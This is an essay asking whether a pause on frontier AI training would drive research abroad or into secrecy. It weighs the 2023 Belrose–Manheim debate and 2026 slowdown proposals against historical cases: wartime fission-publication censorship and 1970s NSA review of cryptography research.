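# Would Restricting Frontier AI Training Push Research Out of Sight? Evidence from Other Restricted Sciences

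## The objection, the kinds of restriction, and how displacement is counted

A pause on frontier AI development would halt frontier training, which is the training of AI models at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day. Such training takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and few companies can pay for it. People who favour a pause think that much more capable systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and that researchers and governments need time to prepare. Some would halt only the large training runs, while others want a research-level pause, which would also cover research into better AI methods.

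A common objection to pausing frontier AI training is that the research would continue in private firms, in other countries or in secret projects, and outsiders would know less about it than before. This has not been tested directly, because no government has yet imposed such a pause. But governments, and sometimes scientists themselves, have restricted research or publication in nuclear physics, cryptography, stem cells, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), dangerous pathogens and patented inventions. Researchers in each of those fields had to decide what to do next, and many of their decisions left evidence.

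### Belrose's objection and Manheim's reply

The best-known version of the objection comes from a September 2023 online debate about pausing AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would do harm in three ways. Safety researchers would be able to test their ideas only on existing models. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump when it ended. The pause would also push work on more capable systems underground and abroad.

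Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the AI group EleutherAI, described how she thought that last effect would come about. Illegal labs in pausing countries would train models remotely, on hardware in countries that had not paused. The researchers least concerned with safety would join foreign labs, many of them by working remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract the investment. Labs that obeyed the letter of the law would look for loopholes, for instance by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using them more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

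Belrose assumes a pause that leaves some countries out, and expects capabilities in those countries to keep improving at a steady but somewhat slower pace. Much of the worry is about who would continue the research, since the people willing to break a rule or move away to avoid it may be the ones who care least about safety. Even if a pause severely cut the volume of research, Belrose could therefore still be right that the remaining research was more dangerous per researcher.

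David Manheim, who had argued for a moratorium in the same debate, answered in the comments under Belrose's essay. He wrote that anyone who says work would simply move to places outside the pause is assuming that international arms control is "fundamentally impossible", even for a technology that might threaten everyone's existence. He thought the assumption was false and complained that Belrose had not argued for it. Belrose replied that governments would very probably fail to agree, and that local pauses would then miss their aim and do harm. She added that she would oppose a global pause even if it worked, because she put the chance of tyranny in that case at 30 to 40%. Evidence about displacement can therefore settle only part of her case.

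The argument then turned to precedent. In *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander records that another participant, Gerald Monroe, pointed to all the countries that had built nuclear weapons. Manheim pointed to the arms treaties that had worked and to international cooperation that had probably kept weapons from spreading further. He also cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer. Manheim admitted that neither is a close match. Industry had substitutes for CFCs, though more expensive ones, and the United Nations declaration against cloning is not binding. Manheim later wrote that Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but not that it was nearly impossible.

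Belrose and Manheim agreed more than the thread suggests. Manheim (2023) had already written in *What's in a Pause?* that a halt by a single company or country would probably fail to slow the wider race and would favour the least responsible actors. Belrose says much the same about partial pauses. They disagree about whether enough countries would join a pause. Neither estimated how many researchers would move if some countries stayed out, or how much those researchers would get done after moving. The history of other sciences offers more evidence on those two quantities than on the prospects of a treaty.

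### Where matters stood in late 2026

Three years later, the companies themselves called for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace frontier model development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further by forcing a pause and outlawing the most advanced AI.

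The same day, David Sacks, a technology investor who has served in the Trump administration, and others raised the international form of the displacement objection, arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei had already conceded much of this, writing that how much democracies can slow down is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If the lead is twelve months and the rival does not slow down, a pause of more than twelve months loses the lead. Astral Codex Ten made the same calculation in 2023, with a lead of two years and a pause of 1.9999 years. This calculation treats the rival's speed as fixed, but if the pause also sends researchers to the rival, the lead runs out sooner.

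In November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation, including outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Legislators had not taken them up. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described policymakers in September as struggling to find consensus, and Terry's (2026) *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* reported on 1 December that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Independent researchers have also drafted an international agreement that would limit both large training runs and some research. Existing rules, such as export controls, may affect AI research marginally, but in early December 2026 these plans for a slower pace or a halt were still proposals.

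### Limiting training and limiting research

Whether a pause would drive research out of sight depends heavily on what it forbids. The size of a training run can be measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A government can therefore set a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which it monitors or forbids a run. GPT-4, the frontier OpenAI model at the time of the 2023 debate, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one participant's estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debaters broadly agreed that under a pause, governments would ban models that used more computing power than, say, GPT-4. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them.

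Research into methods is much harder to see. A few people with an idea and a modest number of chips can find a way to train a model more cheaply, and the result may fit in a short paper or an email. Such improvements, known as algorithmic progress, let the same computing power produce a more capable model, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Alexander imagines a government that forbids everyone but a few regulated companies to own a computer bigger than a laptop. Nobody can train a leading model on laptops today, but if methods keep improving, somebody eventually will.

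Manheim's proposal is of the narrower kind. It leaves academic research on current models legal, along with research to make future systems safer, provided that nobody builds a dangerous system in the process. A university group that studies training methods on small models would have no reason to hide or emigrate, because its work would stay legal. Such a rule displaces little research, but it also stops little. A research-level pause could slow the improvement of methods, but it gives every researcher in the field a reason to consider hiding their work or emigrating. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a research-level pause. The older cases also resemble AI most under that kind of pause, since those restrictions applied to what scientists studied or published.

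### Six kinds of restriction

"Restricted research" covers rules that have little in common. The table lists six kinds of restriction and what researchers can still lawfully do under each.

| Kind of restriction | What it does | What remains lawful | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | Scientists agree among themselves not to do certain work | Everything; only colleagues' disapproval stands in the way | Recombinant DNA, 1974 |
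| Pre-publication review | Authors show a paper to an authority, which can ask for changes, delay or silence | The research itself | US cryptography, early 1980s |
| Funding ban | A government refuses to pay for the work | The same work on other money | US embryonic stem cells, from 2001 |
| Licensing | Only approved people or sites may do the work | The work, under inspection | Dangerous pathogens in the US |
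| Compulsory secrecy | The state forbids disclosure | Often the work, but not talking about it | Secrecy orders on patents |
| Criminal prohibition | The law makes the work itself an offence | Nothing, short of leaving | Embryo research in Germany |

The phrase "driven underground" means something different in each row of the table. A secrecy order deliberately keeps research unpublished. After a funding ban, a scientist can continue openly with a foundation's money, which is displacement but hardly concealment. Continuing in the same country means hiding from the authorities only if the law forbids the work or the scientist lacks a required licence. The proposals of 2026 also fall into different rows. The chief executives' endorsements come closest to a voluntary moratorium, a government power to block risky training runs would work much like a licence, and Sanders proposed a prohibition.

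The length of a restriction matters as well as its kind. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) sorts past moratoriums on technology into those that ended quickly and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. The short-lived ones include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 American moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Few people will move a laboratory abroad to avoid a wait of a few months, since they can use the time to write up old results or plan. A short AI pause might not interrupt anyone, because most of the 2023 debaters, by Alexander's account, thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. A short moratorium that displaced nobody is therefore weak evidence about whether a long one would.

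### Five responses

A researcher who meets a restriction can stop, change topic, change funder, move to another country, or continue without publishing. The first two responses end the restricted work, and the other three displace it. People can combine those three, for example by moving abroad to join a company that publishes nothing, so each person must be counted in only one category.

Changing topic is the response most likely to mislead in the case of AI. Suppose a threshold stops an engineer from training very large models, and the engineer turns to making small ones more efficient. Under the rule, the engineer has changed topic, but the results may still be used in the next frontier model, wherever somebody trains it. A virologist who leaves influenza for plant genetics has more clearly left the restricted work.

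Research that continues unpublished can also be either private or hidden. The authorities know that private research exists, but nobody publishes its results. A company with a known address, a payroll and products on sale can do private research for decades, and much of the leading work in AI is already private. Hidden research is work whose existence is concealed from the authorities. Inspectors can visit a private laboratory and courts can demand its records, but the authorities would first have to find a hidden one. Belrose's scenario includes both kinds, along with researchers who go abroad and might well publish there, and a government would need a different remedy for each.

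### The displacement share

The displacement share is the fraction of the restricted work that is displaced. For example, suppose 100 equally productive researchers in one country all work on a topic that the government then bans.

| Response | Researchers | Does the work continue? | Do papers on the topic appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50 | No | No |
| Change topic | 30 | No | No |
| Change funder, by joining firms that the rule does not bind and that do not publish | 12 | Yes | No |
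| Change country | 5 | Yes | Yes, abroad |
| Continue unpublished | 3 | Yes | No |

Domestic papers on the topic fall to zero. The displacement share is (12 + 5 + 3) / 100, or 20%. Of those 20 researchers, 15 are out of sight in the sense that they publish nothing. Twelve of them do private research in firms, and only the 3 who defy the ban need to hide.

The rate of progress under the ban also depends on how productive displaced researchers are compared with before. If they are half as productive, progress continues at 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, or a tenth, of the old rate. Ten years under the ban would then produce about as much progress as one year without it.

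Both sides could cite this result. Three quarters of the surviving research has gone out of sight, as the objection predicts, but nine tenths of the progress has stopped, as a pause is meant to achieve. Which matters more depends on whether the danger comes from the total amount of research or from what the surviving research is like.

The figure of one half is an assumption that could easily be wrong. Isolation, secrecy and poor equipment lower productivity, but a rich firm may raise it. If the 12 researchers in firms became twice as productive as before while the other 8 worked at half speed, 28% of the old progress would remain, with the displacement share still at 20%. The share also leaves out newcomers, because nobody displaced them. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to promote their own research. Ten new people abroad, working at the full original rate, would double the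 remaining progress from 10% to 20%. Real researchers also differ in ability, so if the best ones move, a headcount understates how much research capacity moves with them.

The displacement share cannot be calculated from publications alone. Domestic papers would fall to zero in the example, but they would also fall to zero if all 100 researchers had stopped (a share of 0%) or had joined firms that do not publish (a share of 100%).

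Tracking named authors across the world's journals helps, but it leaves a wide range of uncertainty. In the example, it would find 5 people still publishing on the topic abroad, 30 publishing on something else, and 65 who had gone silent. Even if the 30 had dropped the old topic, all or none of the 65 might be continuing with it, so the share still working on it could be anywhere from 5% to 70%. Employment records would narrow that range. If they showed that 12 of the silent researchers were at firms known to work on the topic, the lower limit would rise to 17%, and if they showed that another 50 had left research altogether, the upper limit would fall to 20%. The remaining 3 are the ones doing hidden research, and finding them would take an informant, an inspection or, some decades later, an open archive.

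## Credit for being first, and the physicists who tried to stop publishing in 1939

A scientist who continues restricted research without publishing any of it gives up the main reward universities offer. Hiring committees and grant agencies judge scientists largely by their published discoveries, and most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Scientists call this recognition priority. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that property rights in science shrink to "just this one: the recognition by others" of the scientist's part in the result. In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David treated credit as a substitute for profit. Nobody can easily sell a fact about the atomic nucleus or stop others from using it, so the market gives scientists little reason to look for one. Credit gives them a reason, and because they can claim it only by making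 the fact public, it also rewards disclosure.

Scientists' desire to be first can strengthen or weaken a restriction. If nobody can earn credit for banned research, an ambitious academic has little reason to pursue it in secret. But if colleagues elsewhere can still publish, researchers who withhold their results may lose the credit to somebody else for work they had already done.

### What priority is worth

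*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured the penalty for losing such a race in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals make these researchers upload each structure to a shared database before publication, and the database hides it from competitors until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore find teams that had independently finished the same structure and see whose work came out first. They identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017.

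Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, so in a race between two teams the loser got 44% of the citations (0.79 / 1.79). Most of the gap arose because top journals prefer novelty, so losing papers tended to appear in less prestigious ones. Between papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4%. Scientists who had lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

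Losing a race thus harms a scientist's work far less than ruinously, though scientists think the harm is greater than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a beaten paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, whereas the database showed about 3%. Because people act on what they believe, these exaggerated figures may predict behaviour better than the true ones. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects attract the most competitors and are the most rushed. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), researchers in the tightest races uploaded their structures two months sooner than others did, and those structures were of lower quality. In her doctoral thesis, Stein (2021) reports that these patterns are weaker among scientists whose jobs depend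 less on publication, which suggests that the pursuit of credit causes much of the hurry.

The 21% penalty probably understates what a scientist risks by withholding. It applies to teams that had finished their work and published only slightly late. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted papers from teams that had lost the race before submitting. Somebody who stays silent for years while a rival publishes would be much worse off than Hill and Stein's average losing team.

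Salaries give another measure. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. Comparing offers to the same person matters because differences in ability between people otherwise obscure this gap. A 2016 analysis, *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found a raw pay gap of 28% between universities and industry, which fell to 13% after adjusting for the kinds of people who choose each.

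Stern's average also covers a wide range. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some of whom would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get jobs asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and the most able and best trained asked for the most. An employer can therefore pay researchers not to publish, but would have to pay the best ones more.

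### Two laboratories with the same result

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, have independently reached the same dangerous result, and each must decide whether to publish it. The credit is worth a total of 100 points. If both publish, they get 50 each. If both withhold the result, each may still get half the credit later, but delay and uncertainty reduce the value of that half to 25. Each laboratory also values keeping the result from an enemy at 40 points, and loses that benefit if either publishes.

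In the middle column of the table, nobody records who found what and when, so a laboratory that publishes alone takes all the credit. In the right-hand column, each laboratory sends its paper to a journal, which dates and holds it. If one laboratory publishes, the journal immediately prints the other's paper with its original date. The laboratory that withheld its paper is then in roughly the position of Hill and Stein's losing teams, who had also finished their work before the rival's paper appeared, so the table uses their 56 to 44 split of the credit.

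| Choices | Payoffs to A and B without dated papers | Payoffs to A and B with dated papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 65, 65 | 65, 65 |
| A publishes, B withholds | 100, 0 | 56, 44 |
| A withholds, B publishes | 0, 100 | 44, 56 |
| Both publish | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Each laboratory does better if both withhold (65) than if both publish (50). Without dated papers, however, both will publish. A laboratory that expects its rival to stay silent can get 100 by publishing, and one that expects its rival to publish gets 50 by publishing and nothing by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With dated papers, breaking the silence earns only 56, less than the 65 from withholding, so neither laboratory gains by publishing as long as the other stays silent.

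The agreement holds only if delayed credit and secrecy together are worth at least as much to each laboratory as publishing alone. With the figures above, secrecy has to be worth 75 points to each laboratory if papers are not dated, but only 31 if they are. If the laboratories expected a beaten paper to get 59% fewer citations, as the surveyed biologists did, they would expect credit to be split 71 to 29, and secrecy would have to be worth 46. If it were worth only 40, the agreement would collapse because the laboratories were mistaken about credit.

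Even a stable agreement to withhold needs trust to get started. Both laboratories publishing is still a stable outcome in the right-hand column, because a laboratory whose rival publishes gets 50 points by publishing and only 44 by withholding. Suppose secrecy is worth 80 points to each laboratory instead of 40. Without dated papers, a laboratory should withhold only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will too, whereas with dated papers 11% is enough. Trust is harder to establish among more laboratories, because a single defector spoils the secret for everyone. If there are ten rivals and each is 95% likely to keep quiet, the chance that all of them do is only 60%.

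Dated papers cannot persuade scientists to delay publication if they see no danger. If a laboratory places no value on secrecy, it earns 25 points by waiting and at least 50 by publishing. In 1939 most nuclear physicists saw almost no value in secrecy.

### Szilard's plan

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear secrecy for years. In 1933, as a refugee in England, he thought of the chain reaction, in which a particle striking one nucleus releases more particles that strike others. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that in 1935 Szilard proposed an agreement among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him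 of wanting money because he had patented the idea, though he did so partly to control its use.

In January 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought news to America that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. *Bringing the News of Fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how he also protected Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch's credit for being first to explain the experiment behind the news. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that if each fission released more than one neutron, uranium might sustain a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb.

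Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play it down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and prepare. Most physicists' views were closer to Fermi's. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (*Nuclear Fission*, 1986) conclude that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon was too distant to examine closely and considered it a job for the next generation.

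Szilard then learned of a telegram, which a secretary had opened by mistake, describing Frédéric Joliot's experiments in Paris as secret. He guessed that Joliot was working on fission and assumed he was only keeping his results private until they were ready to publish, as scientists ordinarily did. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot that some scientists in New York were thinking of withholding results, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about another matter and mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. Joliot had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first if the French waited.

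No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Both they and Fermi had believed that scientists everywhere were trying to get this result. By Weart's account, only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing that kind of experiment, so they had overestimated the competition, much as the biologists in Hill and Stein's study did.

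The Columbia group had also found the neutrons. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay them.

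Then they heard about the French paper. Fermi said there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not published the most important number, the neutrons released per fission. He also argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because they could read his work while he could not read theirs. The two-laboratory table leaves out this benefit of joining an agreement. If members exchange unpublished papers, an outsider who publishes everything has less information than they do. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the matter at Columbia, took some time to decide.

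### The telegram to Paris

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf drafted a telegram to Halban, an old friend of Weisskopf's. It told him that the Americans had agreed to delay their papers and asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under their proposal, authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would put off printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Szilard's 1935 plan had already included the private exchange, but using journals to certify who had discovered what was new. This use of journals corresponds to the right-hand column of the table.

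The physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend of Szilard's, wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge that American scientists were willing to cooperate but realised that they might suffer if people in other countries published and they did not. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, soon backed the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to help. Bohr doubted that the physicists could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with it. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, which left only the French still to agree.

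Joliot discussed the telegram at length with his colleagues. They later recalled several reasons for refusing, only some of which concerned credit.

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and plutonium was still undiscovered.
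- They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
- They wanted to develop nuclear power for industry, and feared they would have trouble raising the money if others published first.
- They expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, where physicists already understood the importance of chain reactions.

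An American news service had mistakenly reported that the French result merely confirmed an earlier one from the Carnegie Institution. The Washington group had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron, but it looked to the French as though the Americans had already published. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the error. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now", and on 7 April the team sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth instead blames a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent before all the Americans joined the agreement. On either account, the French thought the other side had broken the silence first.

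The dated papers would have protected the French team's credit for being first, but they did not answer its other objections. Papers held unpublished by an editor would not have persuaded anyone to fund a reactor, and they could not change the team's low estimates of the danger and of the chance that everyone else would comply. With both estimates low, publishing was also the better choice in the table.

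Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group asked for its papers to be published. The French estimate appeared on 22 April. It prompted a British physicist to warn his government, and German physicists to write separately to the education ministry and the war office. *The Academy in World War II*, from the National Academies, reports that journals around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission by October 1939.

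### Why a committee succeeded in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Journals in the neutral United States continued to publish on it. Szilard turned to a new government committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. He argued that a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" should not have to give up publication without compensation, and suggested a fund to supplement salaries. Younger men at Columbia had probably objected to his earlier plan on these grounds. Hill and Stein's finding that novices suffer about twice as much as veterans from losing a race supports their objection. The committee did nothing. An admiral who attended one of its meetings in April 1940 suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

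Szilard did what he could alone. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how a nuclear reactor might work and asked the editor not to print it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied when Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, asked too. Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

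Szilard could make such requests only if he heard of a paper before it appeared. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent him one predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, but Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reporting the first step of that process. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

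By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a more systematic check. Smyth says he proposed it to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, in April 1940, while Weart puts the proposal around the beginning of June. Editors unsure whether to print a fission paper would send it to Breit, who would circulate it to a subcommittee that included Wigner, Pegram and the chemist Harold Urey. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers and told editors to hold the others, which went only to a limited number of researchers. Within a year a parent committee covering all research of military interest had the cooperation of 237 journals. No law required any of this, but Smyth reports complete cooperation from the country's scientists.

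The war led scientists to value secrecy more. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were overrunning France as he wrote. Physicists had also learned more about chain reactions, so fewer could dismiss the danger.

The editors' cooperation moved the decision to publish from authors to editors. In 1939 each author could withdraw from the agreement, and the Columbia group did so once it lost hope of French support. In 1940 an American who wanted to publish anyway needed a willing editor, and Tate's office handled nearly all important American physics papers. British journals were little help, since British physicists were withholding their own work. The option of publishing alone, worth 100 points in the table, had more or less disappeared. Breit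 also did not need an agreement with Paris.

Breit also offered deferred credit, telling editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This must have made compliance easier, but Szilard's group had also offered to certify dates in 1939, and that had not been enough. The war and the editors therefore explain more of the difference in outcome than the promise of credit does.

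### What the physicists did instead of publishing

The best available count of the withheld papers comes from the *Physical Review*. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) recounts that in March 1946 Tate listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that their authors had voluntarily withheld. The list covers one journal and is not a total for Breit's committee, but 18 is a small number for a field that had produced almost a hundred articles in its first year.

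Smyth explains that war work absorbed so many physicists that hardly anyone sent the committee papers to review. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that was not secret. According to another TIME report, physicists presented only 50 papers at a 1942 meeting of the American Physical Society, instead of the usual 150 or more. Most of the missing papers were never written for a journal.

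Research on uranium kept growing. In February 1940 the American army and navy provided $6,000 for materials. That November Columbia received a $40,000 contract, and by November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000. The field's budget had grown about fiftyfold in less than two years, but someone judging it by its published papers would have thought it was dying.

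Nearly all the research that the censorship kept out of print therefore continued out of public view. The physicists intended this, because they wanted to build a bomb before Germany did, and their government knew about the work and paid for it. Breit's success is good evidence that scientists can keep quiet under the pressure of war. It is much weaker evidence that they would have stopped working if asked, because those who gave up publication got money, colleagues and an urgent purpose in return.

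### The plutonium papers and Flerov's letter

Two of the papers on Tate's list reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues had sent the first to the journal in January 1941, and the second followed in March. Before printing them, Tate asked the president of the American Physical Society whether he objected. The president agreed that more delay would only hinder research, but suggested consulting Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that neither an author nor the editor was legally required to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would. Much American weapons research stayed secret by law after the war, but the scientists involved had both begun and ended this censorship on their own judgement.

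The papers appeared in April 1946. According to a note printed with Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, the journal received the letter on 28 January 1941, and the authors voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. The journal had thus done what the telegram to Paris proposed. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so they did not lose the credit by waiting five years to publish. But they were unusually well placed, because no rival had published the discovery in the meantime and Smyth's official history had already made plutonium famous. A student who withheld an ordinary thesis could not count on the same result.

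The absence of papers also attracted attention. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, was serving in the military when he searched American journals for recent work on nuclear physics and found none. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, he inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume nuclear research, which had stopped after the German invasion. Breit's committee had kept the results from Flerov, but it could not hide that a busy field had suddenly stopped publishing. Intelligence analysts still watch scientific journals for such gaps.

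Flerov was right, though his evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Physicists had also left their usual subjects for other war work, so the lack of nuclear physics papers could have meant that America's nuclear physicists were all working on radar. By November 1941 the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars, many times what the uranium projects had.

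It is unclear how much difference his letter made. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is not known whether Stalin ever saw it. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly acted on its advice, but the more detailed histories do not support such a direct link. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov worked, reports that one of his letters did reach the official in charge of wartime science. It also reports that Soviet intelligence had the text of a secret British report on the military use of atomic energy by October 1941, half a year before Flerov wrote to Stalin. The Soviet government would therefore probably have learned of the Western work without him. It released Flerov from the army in 1942, and serious work on a Soviet bomb began the following spring.

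## Review before publication: the case of cryptography

Breit's committee reviewed papers in wartime, and the authors wanted their own side to win. In the late 1970s the US government tried something similar in peacetime with researchers in cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret. Most of them saw no need for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long been almost alone in studying the subject. University mathematicians and engineers took it up in the 1970s, as banks and other businesses began to send valuable data between computers.

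*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an account for the National Academies, reports that the agency feared foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, realise that their existing codes were weak, or learn how to read American messages. Codes also stay in use for decades. The agency was already designing equipment meant to last until 2030, so one paper could shorten the useful life of many machines.

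### A letter, a secrecy order and two grants

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that speakers who presented papers on cryptography at a symposium it was planning might be breaking the Arms Export Control Act. The law treated codes with military uses as munitions, and describing one to an audience that included foreigners could count as exporting it. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

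The society held the symposium anyway, and the government prosecuted nobody. Professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the speakers would have their universities' legal backing. Pierce (1984) explains in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Stanford's lawyers told a student the university would pay to defend a professor in court but might not pay to defend a student. The student's adviser therefore gave the talk.

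That October the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the patent office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler. *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999) reports that they planned to sell it for $100. Both sets of inventors went public, and within months the government lifted both orders, which the NSA called mistakes.

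The agency also tried to influence who got research funding. According to Pierce, it claimed in 1975 that it alone could fund research on cryptography. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, found no basis for this claim. In 1977 the foundation agreed to let the agency comment on proposals, but said it would not accept an unexplained recommendation to reject one.

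In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, a widely used cipher. He wrote that publishing the results would seriously harm national security and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's award required him to show the foundation any result that might need classifying and then wait up to 60 days before publishing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, refused this wording. MIT already sent every cryptography paper to the NSA when it sent copies to colleagues for comment. The foundation agreed to different terms, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. Another researcher turned down a foundation grant because he feared the NSA would end up controlling his work.

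### The voluntary system

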